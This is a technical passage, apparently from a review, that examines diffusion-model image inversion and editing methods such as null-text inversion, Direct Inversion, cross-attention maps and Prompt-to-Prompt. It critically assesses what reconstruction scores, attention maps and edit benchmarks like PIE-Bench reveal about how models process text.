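Likelihood is a doubtful measure of how normal the code looks, however, because a code made entirely of zeros would score highest and look nothing like noise. The reported averages lie between roughly −22,800 and −23,200, while a typical random draw of 16,384 numbers would score about −23,250. The codes were therefore more "likely" than real noise, so their values were slightly too close to zero overall. This agrees with the finding by Staniszewski and colleagues that DDIM codes vary too little in smooth parts of the picture. Inverting at w =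 1 may still be the best choice for editing, but this measure only weakly supports it.

### Tuning the caption's own embedding

When Mokady and colleagues tuned the caption's embedding around the same saved path, the reconstructions were about as accurate as with null-text inversion, but the edits were poor. Visual information about the whole picture often collected in one or a few tokens. In a photograph of goats in a desert, replacing "desert" with "forest" or "snow" distorted the goats' heads, apparently because the embedding of "desert" also held some information about the goats. The word's attention map was also less accurate than with null-text inversion.

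This comparison is stronger evidence than the random-caption test against relying on reconstruction scores. Both versions used a fitting caption and the same saved path, and both produced accurate pictures. PSNR did not show that one version had spoilt the words needed for editing.

Reimann, Buchheim and Döllner (2026) found a similar trade-off in *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models*. They trained additional networks that let users adjust one aspect of a picture's style, such as the width of its outlines, with a numerical setting. To edit real pictures, they adapted null-text inversion to tune the embedding for a setting of zero and leave the empty prompt's embedding unchanged. Tuning both embeddings together reconstructed their example picture more accurately, but the edited picture failed to follow the setting, which was meant to change its darkest tones, and acquired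 unwanted new structures. This is only one example, but it fits the explanation that extra adjustable numbers absorb details of the picture that then interfere with the edit.

### Negative-prompt inversion

If tuning only brings the empty prompt's prediction close to the caption's, one could put the caption there from the start. Miyake and colleagues do this in negative-prompt inversion. With the source prompt in both places, the guided prediction becomes

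w × caption prediction + (1 − w) × caption prediction = caption prediction

at every guidance scale. Reconstruction therefore uses no guidance at all, as they point out themselves. Guidance returns only for editing, when the target prompt replaces the source prompt in the first term but not in the second. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two prompts.

The substitution drops the step-error term from the formula for the tuned prediction, which is justified if neighbouring steps give equal predictions. Miyake and colleagues prove that the substitution is exact when the model is perfect and there is only one picture to learn, but they acknowledge that these assumptions are too strong for practical use. Under these assumptions, the model would also predict the same noise for every prompt, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a true caption to a false one.

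They also compared the embeddings that null-text inversion produces with the pictures' captions. As sampling approached the clean picture, the tuned empty-prompt embedding became more similar to the picture's own caption, while its similarity to other pictures' captions stayed around zero. The source prompt was always the picture's own caption, and the tuning has to imitate the source prompt to cancel guidance, so the increase in similarity could come from the prompt rather than from the picture. With a random source prompt, the tuned predictions should move towards that prompt instead. Repeating the comparison with random captions would show whether the picture's content has any separate influence.

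The tuned embedding was also far from a perfect match for the caption. Late in sampling, when the picture is nearly clean, the noise predictions from the embedding and the caption differed more than those from two unrelated captions. Miyake and colleagues attribute this to accumulated optimisation errors and argue that predictions this late hardly affect the result.

They tested reconstruction on 100 COCO pictures with their own captions, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 steps.

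| Method | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion, regenerated with guidance | 14.05 | 0.528 | 5 seconds |
| Negative-prompt inversion | 23.38 | 0.160 | 5 seconds |
| Null-text inversion | 26.11 | 0.075 | 130 seconds |

Cancelling guidance raised PSNR by 9.3 dB, and tuning the embeddings added another 2.7 dB. When the average PSNRs are converted to squared error, cancelling guidance accounts for about 94% of the total improvement, so most of what the three million tuned numbers achieve is possible without tuning. The remaining gap appears to come mainly from step error, because negative-prompt inversion came closer to null-text inversion with more steps. With 500 steps it took 46 seconds, still about a third of the time null-text inversion needed with 50.

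At 50 steps, negative-prompt inversion reconstructed some pictures badly. People vanished or turned into different people, one duck came out as scattered pieces, and a skier lost a pole. Null-text inversion reconstructed all of these pictures, and the duck also improved when negative-prompt inversion used more steps. The model could therefore represent the duck, and the first reconstruction failed because the steps were too large.

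### Direct Inversion

Ju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Inversion*, achieve an exact reconstruction with three extra lines of code. Their method also saves the latents from DDIM inversion, but it corrects the sampled latent directly instead of adjusting an input to the network. At each step of the source run, it computes

offset = z*ₜ₋₁ − latent after the guided step

and adds the offset to the latent after the guided step. The sum is simply z*ₜ₋₁. The source run therefore follows the saved path exactly, apart from rounding, and ends at the encoded photograph.

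The network's prediction cancels out of this sum, so the result is the same for every caption and guidance scale. Direct Inversion, like EDICT, would work even with random weights. However, EDICT has to recover the picture from its final codes, while Direct Inversion uses saved information at every step. Its 50 offsets contain 819,200 numbers, slightly more than the uncompressed picture does.

The target run copies information from the source run and starts from the same noise code, but it receives no offsets, so the new prompt can move it away from the saved path. When Ju and colleagues also corrected the target run towards the saved path, it preserved more of the photograph but followed the new prompt much less.

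Direct Inversion raises three objections to null-text inversion. First, it is slow, taking 148 seconds per picture in the paper's test, against 28 for Direct Inversion (both times include the edit). Second, it usually stops before the correction is complete. Third, it gives the network embeddings unlike those used in training, which may harm the edit as well as the reconstruction. The paper's experiment offers some support for the third objection, since edits matched the target prompt slightly better when only the source run used the tuned embeddings.

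The offsets could be more informative than the reconstruction, because comparing their sizes under a correct caption and a random one would show how much correction the inversion needs with each. But as with the mismatch error, a large offset would only mean that the network responds to the caption, not that the caption is wrong.

Newer models can use the same kind of correction. *DirectEdit* (2026) adds residuals to the latents of flow-based models and compares their role to that of the tuned embeddings in null-text inversion. It reports more accurate reconstruction and better editing than null-text inversion, without optimising for each picture. If its residuals restore a saved path as Direct Inversion's offsets do, an accurate reconstruction under a random caption would again be almost no evidence of how the model processes text.

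### Reconstruction as evidence and the aims of these methods

As the corrections improve, the reconstruction depends less on what the network has learned. Plain DDIM inversion still relies on the network making consistent predictions in both directions, but with Direct Inversion, the PSNR of the source run measures only the autoencoder. A high score from a corrected method therefore can't show whether the model represents what is in the photograph, even if a false caption gives the same score.

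These methods are editing tools, and their developers never offered them as tests of concepts. Mokady and colleagues present the random-caption result as a practical advantage, because users don't need to find the exact wording and can even take the source prompt from automatic captioning software. They also say that a random caption is a bad choice for editing. Ju and colleagues separate the two runs so that one can preserve the photograph while the other follows the text.

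This reply is correct, so the random-caption result is not a defect in null-text inversion. The mistake is to treat a reconstruction score as a measure of understanding, which the method was not built to provide. The caption still matters a great deal for editing. Mokady and colleagues inverted one photograph of a woman under three captions, which mentioned the forest around her, the drawing on her shirt or her blue hair. All three inversions succeeded, but a user who wanted to replace the drawing needed a source caption that mentioned it.

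## Cross-attention maps on inverted images

The source caption had to mention the drawing on the woman's shirt because the editing method works through cross-attention maps, and only words in the caption have maps. If the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "mirror" covers the mirror, the network has linked each word to a region of the picture. PSNR can't reveal such links, so the maps seem to be a better test of what the model recognises than a reconstruction score, although a word for something absent from the picture also gets a map, which can look just as convincing.

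### How a word gets its map

A word's map consists of its cross-attention weights at each image position. To compute them, the model compares the position's query with each word's key to get a score. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total for that position, so every weight is positive, even for a word that matches nothing there.

This example uses only two positions in the photograph of the cat by the mirror, one on the cat's ear and one on the mirror's frame. The prompt has three tokens: the marker that opens every prompt, "cat" and "mirror". Their assumed scores, in that order, are 1, 2 and 0 at the ear, and 1, 0 and 2 at the frame. At the ear, the exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "cat" has a weight of 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. Replacing "mirror" with "bicycle", which matches both positions less well, lowers the third score to −0.5 at the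 ear and 0 at the frame.

| Words in the prompt | Position | Opening marker | "cat" | "mirror" or "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, mirror | Ear | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| cat, mirror | Frame | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| cat, bicycle | Ear | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| cat, bicycle | Frame | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The photograph contains no bicycle, but "bicycle" still has a map, with more weight on the mirror's frame than on the ear. If a heat map divides each word's weights by that word's highest weight, "bicycle" gets 1 at the frame and 0.27 at the ear, while "mirror" gets 1 and 0.14. Both maps then highlight the mirror, and only the raw weights show that "bicycle" gets about a third as much weight at the frame as "mirror" does.

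The weight of "cat" at the frame also rises from 0.09 to 0.21, although its score stays the same. It rises because "mirror" no longer receives most of the weight. A word's map therefore depends on the other words in the prompt. Much of the weight that doesn't go to words goes to the opening marker, which describes nothing.

Stable Diffusion repeats this calculation many times. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which compute their own queries and keys in parallel, the layers work at different resolutions, and the whole network runs again at every step. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined all of these weights into a single map per word. Their method, DAAM, enlarges every small map to the size of the picture and adds them up:

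D(word, position) = sum over steps, layers and heads of the word's weight at that position

Averaging instead of adding would give a map of the same shape. To turn the map into a mask, DAAM keeps every position where D is at least τ times its maximum, with τ between 0.3 and 0.5. Because the threshold depends on each word's own maximum, every word's mask contains at least one position. In the example, "bicycle" and "mirror" have the same mask at τ = 0.4.

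Adding up the attention maps from all heads may not work best, because different heads respond to different kinds of concepts. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) reports better maps when only selected heads are included.

### Controls for a convincing map

The simplest check compares a word's map with a segmentation mask, which outlines the object. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the map and mask share divided by the total area they cover together. The average IoU, in percent, is called mIoU. This score needs a baseline because a map that covers the whole picture has an IoU equal to the object's share of the picture's area. A map of whatever stands out most in the picture may also score well, whichever word it belongs to.

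The raw attention weight for a word whose object is not in the image, such as "bicycle" in the example, provides a baseline. The raw weight for "cat" on the cat should be clearly higher.

Replacing "cat" with "dog" in the prompt for a photograph of a cat tests whether the network can tell the two apart. If the map for "dog" covers the cat as strongly as the map for "cat" does, the maps show where the animal is but not that the network distinguishes cats from dogs. The new word should take the old one's place in the sentence, because the text encoder mixes the meanings of surrounding words into each token.

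Inverted photographs suit this comparison because plain inversion at w = 1 should reconstruct nearly the same image whether the prompt contains "cat" or "dog". In ordinary generation, replacing "cat" with "dog" would change the picture, and that alone could change the map.

### Alignment on generated pictures

Tang and colleagues tested DAAM with Stable Diffusion 2.0 on two sets of 100 generated images. One set used captions from COCO. For the other, they randomly swapped nouns between captions to get scenes that were probably not in the model's training data. They then hand-outlined the objects named in the prompts. The table gives the mIoU over all nouns for DAAM and three alternatives: a mask of the whole image, STEGO (which segments images without using text) and CLIPSeg (which uses text and was trained on segmented images).

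| Method | COCO captions | Swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| STEGO | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg | 71.6 | 70.9 |

Stable Diffusion was never trained on outlines, so DAAM's score is good evidence that the model's attention weights contain information about where objects are. The maps were almost as accurate for the odd scenes as for the ordinary ones. However, DAAM's lead over STEGO is only 7 points on ordinary captions and 4 on swapped nouns, so a method that never sees the prompt can achieve much of the score. Tang and colleagues also outlined only objects that appeared in the picture, so a noun that the model had failed to draw could not lower the score, whatever its map highlighted.

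Another of their experiments did include missing objects. For prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion tended to draw one animal and leave out the other. The maps of two nouns overlapped more when the nouns were closely related, and when the picture didn't match the prompt. The map for the missing animal seems to partly cover the animal that was drawn, much as the map for "bicycle" covered the mirror.

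They also had people rate how well the maps reflected words of all kinds. Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored around "good", and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". The raters saw each word only with its own map, so the ratings don't show whether another word's map would have seemed just as plausible.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, tested whether a word can be identified from its attention map. They generated pictures from templates with ten colours and ten animals, such as "a red car" or "a tiger standing in the park", and used a small classifier to predict the colour or animal from the map alone. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The classifier's average accuracy across layers was 93% to 98% for the five animals in the main results and 76% to 93% for five colours.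 With self-attention maps, which involve no text directly, accuracy was 36% to 59% for animals and at most 19% for colours.

The map for "car" also revealed the car's colour to some extent. The classifier recognised orange 80% of the time, white 54% and yellow only 16%. The map for "a" revealed very little, probably because CLIP's text encoder passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the colour can reach "car" but not the "a" before it. A word's map can therefore reflect the meanings of earlier words as well as its own. In "a cat beside a bicycle", part of the weight for "bicycle" might come from information about the cat in its embedding.

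High accuracy in this test doesn't show that the network matched the word to the picture correctly. Each prompt produced different pictures, so the classifier could have used the key of the word "tiger", the tiger's outline, or both. Running the same test on a single inverted photograph under ten animal words would remove the differences in outline. The remaining accuracy would come from the words, and one could check whether the right word got the most weight.

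### Alignment on real photographs

Attention maps of real photographs are harder to interpret in newer models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, which process image and text tokens in a joint attention layer. The softmax at each image position runs over the other image positions as well as the words, so the words' weights alone no longer add up to 1. The word embeddings also change from layer to layer as they take in information from the image.

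*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) is a method for such models that can map words that aren't in the prompt. It adds tokens for concepts such as "cat" or "sky". These tokens draw information from the picture and from one another, but they don't change how the model processes the picture or the prompt. At each layer, the method compares the output for an image position with the output for each concept. A softmax over the concepts then gives the map, so a concept that isn't in the picture still receives some weight.

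They tested this on photographs with Flux-Schnell, a fast version of Flux. They added random noise to the photographs instead of inverting them, usually halfway up the noise scale, and ran the network on the result. The photographs came from two segmentation datasets. ImageNet-Segmentation has 4,276, most with one central object. PascalVOC supplied 930 with a single class each, and a further test with several classes. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

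| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO attention | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| DAAM with SDXL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention in Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

DINO, a vision network that takes no text, scored higher than both ordinary kinds of cross-attention map on images of single objects. A good score on such images may therefore mean only that the map found the main object. Helbling and colleagues also gave every text-based method the name of the class in the image, along with a few fixed background words, and didn't report scores for wrong names.

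With several classes, each region has to be matched to the right word, and DAAM's score falls to 11.0. The drop doesn't reflect confusion between words alone, because the scoring also changes from separating one object from its background to choosing the strongest word at each position. One possible reason for the drop is that DAAM's raw totals are higher overall for some words than for others, so a word with high weights everywhere is chosen even in regions where it doesn't belong. ConceptAttention scores far higher, which suggests that the model contains the information needed to place each word and that raw attention weights are a poor way to extract it.

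*Seg4Diff* (2025) applies a more direct method to Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev. It also adds noise to photographs instead of inverting them. The prompt lists the classes in the photograph, such as "car mountain sky water", and the method assigns each position to the class with the highest attention weight in one well-chosen layer. Layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3 gave an mIoU of 89.2 on PascalVOC, 62.0 on COCO objects and 34.2 on ADE20K, which has many more kinds of object and more crowded scenes. Flux.1-dev scored 83.1, 50.6 and 23.9 on the same datasets.

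The PascalVOC figure probably overstates how good the maps are. The prompt names only classes that are present, and the score leaves out the background, so if a photograph contains one class, every scored position is assigned to the right class however poor the map is. Adding a few absent classes to each prompt would have made the test much harder.

*Seg4Diff* reports a test close to an absent-word control, with a prompt made up entirely of padding tokens, which have no meaning of their own. The maps of individual tokens still covered coherent objects or parts of objects. Masks made from these maps scored an mIoU of 54.9 on PascalVOC and 44.9 on ADE20K. These figures aren't comparable with those for named classes, because the scoring matched each true object to the mask that fitted it best. A clean, object-shaped map is therefore no evidence that its token means that object. The model's image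 features already divide the picture into objects, and the map of a meaningless token can match one of them.

### Leakage on inverted photographs

Mokady and colleagues require the source caption to name the part to be edited so that the map for that part is meaningful. But the softmax gives every word in the caption a map, even if the caption is random, so naming the drawing on the shirt may not be enough to make its map meaningful.

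Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Prompt Learning*, examined how such maps fail when the caption is right. They inverted photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using both DDIM inversion and null-text inversion. The two methods gave similar maps, as expected if null-text inversion retraces the DDIM path. In pictures with several objects, the map for a noun often spread to the background or to a similar object nearby. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for one animal can extend to the other. In a picture of a cake with flowers below it, the map for "cake" also covered some of the flowers.

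To measure this leakage, they collected 100 photographs with several objects each, checked the segmentation masks by hand and calculated the IoU at every threshold from 0 to 1. They published the results only as curves, so there is no single figure to compare with those for generated images. The maps are also only 16 × 16, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 512-pixel image, which limits how closely any map can follow an outline.

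Their remedy adjusts the embeddings of the nouns at every step. It penalises overlap between the maps of different nouns and overlap with the background, and it rewards each noun for having at least one region of high weight. The two overlap penalties did not improve the maps on their own, but they helped when combined with the reward. In a study with 20 participants and 60 pairs of edited pictures, participants chose the edit made with the repaired maps over the one made with null-text inversion alone 87.2% of the time.

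The repaired maps are useful for editing but are weaker evidence about the model, because the method has adjusted the token for "cat" and trained it to produce a clean map. The unadjusted maps, in which attention leaks outside the cat, are better evidence of what the network does with the ordinary word.

To find the background, Wang and colleagues grouped the image positions by self-attention and treated a group as background if it had little weight in every noun's cross-attention map. This was reliable even when the maps confused one object with another. Like DINO's result on single objects, it suggests that cross-attention maps are better at separating objects from their surroundings than at matching objects to words.

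### When the words have their effect

Summing a map over all steps also treats every step as equally important. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* that text acts mainly in the early steps of generation. They generated images from 1,000 COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 25 steps per image, and measured how much the cross-attention layers' output changed between consecutive steps. The changes shrank towards zero within the first 5 to 10 steps.

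A settled output could still matter to the image, so they also removed the text at different times. Replacing the prompt with the empty prompt after step 10 hardly changed a picture of an astronaut riding a horse. Using the empty prompt for the first 10 steps and the real prompt afterwards gave a very different picture. On the COCO validation set, pictures made with the late prompt also had a worse FID, a standard measure of realism, than pictures generated with the prompt but no extra guidance.

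Emptying the prompt also turns off guidance, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of amplifying them. The experiment also used generated images, so the early steps started from random noise. An inverted photograph starts from a noise code that already contains much of its layout, so the text may have less influence from the beginning.

T-GATE, the method that came out of this work, stops recalculating cross-attention after a chosen step and reuses the stored output. Reusing it from step 10 slightly improved FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. For PixArt-α, a transformer, it worsened FID from 9.7 to 11.3, but waiting until step 15 avoided this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that T-GATE may slightly weaken the match between text and image, which FID doesn't measure.

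Early interaction between image and text also appears to matter in newer transformers. *TSGate* (2026) argues that models need it to follow varied prompts well, along with control over attention sinks (tokens that receive a lot of attention weight regardless of their meaning).

If text matters mainly in the first 10 of 25 steps, 60% of the steps summed in a DAAM map come from a period when removing the text would hardly change the picture. Yet Tang and colleagues found that all time steps contributed to the accuracy of their masks. The two studies used slightly different models and step counts, but together they suggest that late attention can locate an object well while having little effect on it.

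### Alignment without influence

Unlike PSNR, a map can show that the network has mistaken one thing for another. For example, "dog" may get more weight than "cat" on the cat, or the weight for "mirror" may be on the wrong object. Such errors can be measured by comparing the map with a mask, which fits Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong. If a map also passed the tests with absent and swapped words, it would be good evidence that the network's response to a word depends on what the picture contains.

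An accurate cross-attention map for a word would not be evidence that the word put the object in the image. In ConceptAttention, the image tokens do not attend to the added concept tokens, so the concept "cat" can have an excellent map without affecting any pixel. The maps get their accuracy from the concept tokens' attention to the image. When Helbling and colleagues blocked that attention, the mIoU on ImageNet-Segmentation fell from 71.0 to 34.9.

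Ordinary cross-attention does affect the image, but on an inverted photograph the map for "cat" may cover the cat mostly because the latent already contains a cat for the word to match. The cat also comes back under an empty prompt. Mo and colleagues even got better reconstructions when they gave every token the same weight at every position, which removes the maps.

A word's effect also depends on its value vector, so a word with a high attention weight may change little if its value is small. The network can also carry image information past the layer unchanged. *Seg4Diff* finds that in Stable Diffusion 3 the text values are especially large in layer 9, which also gives the best maps. This correlation makes it more likely, but does not prove, that the maps from that layer reflect real influence.

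Establishing a cause requires an intervention. Tang and colleagues considered changing the input slightly to see which parts of the picture changed, but in pilot experiments even minor changes produced very different pictures. *Seg4Diff* instead intervenes inside the network. It blurs the attention weights across neighbouring tokens in one layer, keeping the total weight on the text the same, and generates the picture again. Blurring layer 9 produced pictures that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring other layers mostly caused minor damage.

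Layer 9 therefore helps carry the prompt into generated pictures. But the blur affects every word at once, so it can't show that "bear" produced the bear. Testing a single word on a photograph requires changing that word during regeneration while keeping the noise code and the rest of the prompt the same.

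## Editing an inverted image by changing its prompt

Changing one word of a prompt tests that word's effect on the image. For example, "cat" can be changed to "tiger" in the prompt for the photograph of the cat by the mirror. If a tiger replaces the cat and the mirror stays the same, the word has affected the image, which neither an accurate reconstruction nor a well-placed attention map could show. In practice the result is harder to interpret because most editing methods also copy attention maps from a second run, some edit photographs without any noise code, and the usual scores can favour edits that change far too much or nothing at all.

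### From "cat" to "tiger"

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), Hertz, Mokady and colleagues introduced the editing method used in most of these experiments. They built it on Imagen, a Google model that generates a 64 × 64 picture and then enlarges it, and they mostly edited pictures that the model had generated. Mokady and colleagues later combined the method with null-text inversion and Stable Diffusion to edit photographs, including this one.

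1. Invert the photograph with the source prompt "a cat sitting next to a mirror" and keep the noise code.
2. Start two runs from that code: a source run with the source prompt, and a target run with "a tiger sitting next to a mirror".
3. During the early steps, replace the target run's cross-attention maps with those of the source run. The target run keeps its own values, so the map for "cat" now distributes the value of "tiger".
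4. After a chosen step, let the target run use its own maps, so that the shape can change where a tiger differs from a cat.

Write M for the source run's attention weights and M* for the target run's own. The step number t counts down during generation, so the rule for replacing a word is

weights in the target run = M while t ≥ τ, and M* once t < τ

where τ sets how long the copying lasts.

In the earlier example, "cat" had a weight of 0.67 at the cat's ear and 0.09 at the mirror's frame. If the value of "cat" is 1 and the value of "tiger" is 3 (real values are vectors), replacing the first value with the second while keeping the map raises the layer's output by 0.67 × 2 = 1.34 at the ear and by 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 at the frame. The change is about seven times larger at the ear than at the frame, although the target run never had to match "tiger" to any part of the picture.

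Prompt-to-Prompt also handles two other kinds of edit. When the user adds a phrase, such as changing "a castle next to a river" to "children drawing of a castle next to a river", the method copies the maps of the words both prompts share and uses the new prompt's maps for the added words. To strengthen or weaken the effect of a word, such as "fluffy" in "a fluffy red ball", it multiplies that word's map by a number between −2 and 2. The other maps stay the same, so the weights at each position no longer add up to 1.

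### Results on photographs

In a user study by Mokady and colleagues, 50 participants compared four edits of the same photograph, presented in random order, and chose the one that best applied the requested change while preserving most of the original details. They chose null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt 65.1% of the time, Text2LIVE 16.6%, SDEdit 14.5% and VQGAN+CLIP 3.8%. The study compared whole editing systems, and Text2LIVE and VQGAN+CLIP rely on CLIP instead of a text-to-image diffusion model, so it can't isolate the contribution of the inversion.

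In their object-replacement test on ImageNet pictures, the classifier recognised the requested object in 61.1% of the results, compared with 51.3% for FlexIT, the best competing method, and 36.5% for SDEdit. This is a more direct measure of whether the target word worked, but it doesn't measure changes to the rest of the picture. The remaining 38.9% are hard to explain because the model, the copied maps or the classifier could have caused the failure.

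Ju and colleagues built PIE-Bench to measure both how well an edit follows the new prompt and how well it preserves the rest of the picture. Its 700 pictures cover nine specific kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, changing an object's content, pose, colour or material, and changing the background or the style. A tenth group contains free-form edits written by volunteers. For the nine specific kinds, a captioning model wrote the source prompts, GPT-4 wrote the target prompts, and people corrected both. Annotators also outlined the region that each edit should change, so CLIP score can be calculated for the whole picture or only that region.

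The table gives their results with Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP scores are multiplied by 100. Blended Latent Diffusion, in the last row, takes the annotators' outline as input and edits only inside it.

| Method | Background PSNR (dB) | CLIP score, whole picture | CLIP score, edited region |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion + Prompt-to-Prompt | 17.87 | 25.01 | 22.44 |
| Null-text inversion + Prompt-to-Prompt | 27.03 | 24.75 | 21.86 |
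| Negative-prompt inversion + Prompt-to-Prompt | 26.21 | 24.61 | 21.87 |
| Direct Inversion + Prompt-to-Prompt | 27.22 | 25.02 | 22.10 |
| EDICT + Prompt-to-Prompt | 29.79 | 23.09 | 20.32 |
| EDICT alone | 26.76 | 24.46 | 21.56 |
| Blended Latent Diffusion with outline | 29.13 | 25.72 | 23.56 |

### Good scores for bad edits

Plain DDIM inversion has by far the worst background PSNR in the table but the highest CLIP score in the edited region of all the inversion methods. Miyake and colleagues found the same pattern on 100 COCO pictures. After edits with Prompt-to-Prompt, DDIM inversion had a CLIP score of 25.10, null-text inversion 24.07 and negative-prompt inversion 23.77, although DDIM inversion had the worst reconstruction PSNR of the three. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.7 and overlap, so this small test alone doesn't establish the ranking. On PIE-Bench, the CLIP scores for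 the whole picture follow the same order.

The likely reason is that DDIM inversion under strong guidance doesn't keep the picture close to the photograph. Guidance can redraw the scene to fit the target prompt, and CLIP compares the result only with that prompt, so a new picture of a tiger by a mirror could score very well. PSNR has the opposite weakness, because an editor that returned the photograph unchanged would get an almost perfect score.

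Miyake and colleagues therefore consider both kinds of score, and judge DDIM inversion's edits to be worse overall because they differ too much from the originals. This is a sensible way to compare editors, but a failed edit can still score well on both. Prompt-to-Prompt is bad at changing poses and mostly leaves the picture as it was. Yet Ju and colleagues found that pose edits had the highest whole-picture CLIP score of any kind of edit, 26.24, and they suspect that CLIP is insensitive to pose. If so, a photograph of a sitting dog matches "a standing dog" almost as well as "a sitting dog", and an editor that leaves the photograph unchanged gets a high score on both measures.

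Blended Latent Diffusion has the best CLIP scores in the table and the second-best background preservation, but Ju and colleagues found that the edited part often didn't fit its surroundings. Its structure distance was 81.42, compared with 11.65 for Direct Inversion.

Average scores can also be misleading. If an editing method returned half of the photographs unchanged and replaced the other half with new pictures of the requested object, its average PSNR and CLIP scores could both look respectable even though none of the edits was correct.

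Human judges can notice these failures if they see the right pictures. *Don't Forget your Inverse DDIM for Image Editing* (Gomez-Trenado, Mesejo and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor, SAGE, and compares it with several others in a user study. SAGE starts from a DDIM noise code and adjusts the latent at each step to keep the self-attention maps close to those saved during inversion. Participants saw two edits at a time and chose the better one on structure, background, agreement with the prompt and overall quality.

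| Share of answers preferring SAGE to Direct Inversion | PIE-Bench | MagicBrush |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 55.4% | 52.0% |
| Background | 62.5% | 55.3% |
| Agreement with the prompt | 52.7% | 46.5% |
| Overall | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Participants judged overall quality without seeing the original photograph, so they couldn't penalise an attractive edit for changing the wrong things. The margins are also small. If the 1,540 answers on MagicBrush divide evenly among the four questions, each percentage is based on about 385 answers, and a result of 52.7% would often occur by chance. Gomez-Trenado and colleagues report statistical significance after combining several tests, but the abstract greatly overstates the result by saying that all 47 participants preferred SAGE.

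The comparison is still useful because SAGE is worse at reconstruction. On PIE-Bench pictures it reached 24.7 dB, while Direct Inversion reached 27.1 dB, almost the maximum the autoencoder allows. Despite this 2.4 dB advantage, people did not prefer Direct Inversion's edits.

A failed edit is also weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Ju and colleagues present cases in which four editing methods fail but Blended Latent Diffusion succeeds with the correct outline. The model could draw what the prompt described, but the other methods failed to put it in the right place. Results also depend on settings, even with the same model and words. Gomez-Trenado and colleagues edited the cat by the mirror into a tiger at various strengths of text guidance and self-attention guidance. Strong self-attention guidance with weak text guidance pushed the result back towards the original cat, while the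 reverse favoured the tiger.

### Copied maps and the layout

Prompt-to-Prompt copies cross-attention maps because changing one word of the prompt while keeping the noise fixed usually changes the whole picture. Hertz and colleagues generated a lemon cake, then reused the noise with the prompt "pumpkin cake" and got a cake with a completely different shape and layout. When they also copied the maps, the cake and background stayed in place, and even the lemons beside the cake became pumpkins.

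The copied maps can also outweigh the effect of the new word. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and copied no maps, the car appeared in a new scene. Copying maps during more steps preserved more of the original image, and copying them at every step produced a bicycle instead of a car. A user who saw only that picture might wrongly conclude that the word "car" had no effect.

For photographs, the best evidence is the comparison of DDIM inversion with Direct Inversion in the PIE-Bench table. Direct Inversion corrects only the source run. The target run uses the same noise code, prompt and guidance scale with both methods, and differs only in what Prompt-to-Prompt copies from the source run. This change in the copied content alone raised background PSNR from 17.87 to 27.22 dB. Much of the layout in a successful edit therefore comes from the source run during the edit, and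 the noise code alone doesn't preserve it.

Even without Prompt-to-Prompt, EDICT's edits kept the background at a PSNR of 26.76 dB, about as well as null-text inversion with copied attention maps. Adding Prompt-to-Prompt raised background PSNR by 3 dB but lowered the CLIP score in the edited region from 21.56 to 20.32. EDICT's pair of codes evidently held much of the layout already, and the copied maps suppressed some of the requested change. The codes may have held the layout because editing with EDICT often stops the inversion before the latent reaches full noise, which would leave part of the photograph visible in them.

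Gomez-Trenado and colleagues also tested SAGE with and without copied cross-attention maps. Copying them for the first 5 of 50 steps reduced structure distance slightly, from 15.7 to 14.7, and barely changed the CLIP score in the edited region, from 22.0 to 21.9. But both versions used SAGE's self-attention guidance, which also preserves the layout, so the version without copied maps didn't rely on the noise code alone to preserve it.

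### The source prompt in the noise code

In *Source Prompt Disentangled Inversion for Boosting Image Editability with Diffusion Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a noise code from DDIM inversion contains traces of the source prompt, which interfere with the target prompt. They generated a picture from random noise with the prompt "A spiderman in the city" and then asked for his left hand to be raised. The edit worked from the original noise, but when they inverted the picture and started from the recovered code, the left hand disappeared.

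Li and colleagues blame DDIM inversion's use of the neighbouring latent, which generation under the source prompt has already shaped. Their method, SPDInv, makes the usual DDIM guess for the next latent, then adjusts it by gradient descent until the guess satisfies the exact inversion equation or the number of updates reaches a limit. The early inversion steps, where errors tend to be largest, need the most updates. They report considerably fewer artefacts in the edited pictures.

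SPDInv probably gives better codes, but "disentangled" overstates how independent they are of the source prompt. Solving the exact inversion equation removes the step error, including any part that depends on the prompt. But the equation itself contains the prompt, so the correct solution still depends on it, as the different codes in the one-dimensional example showed.

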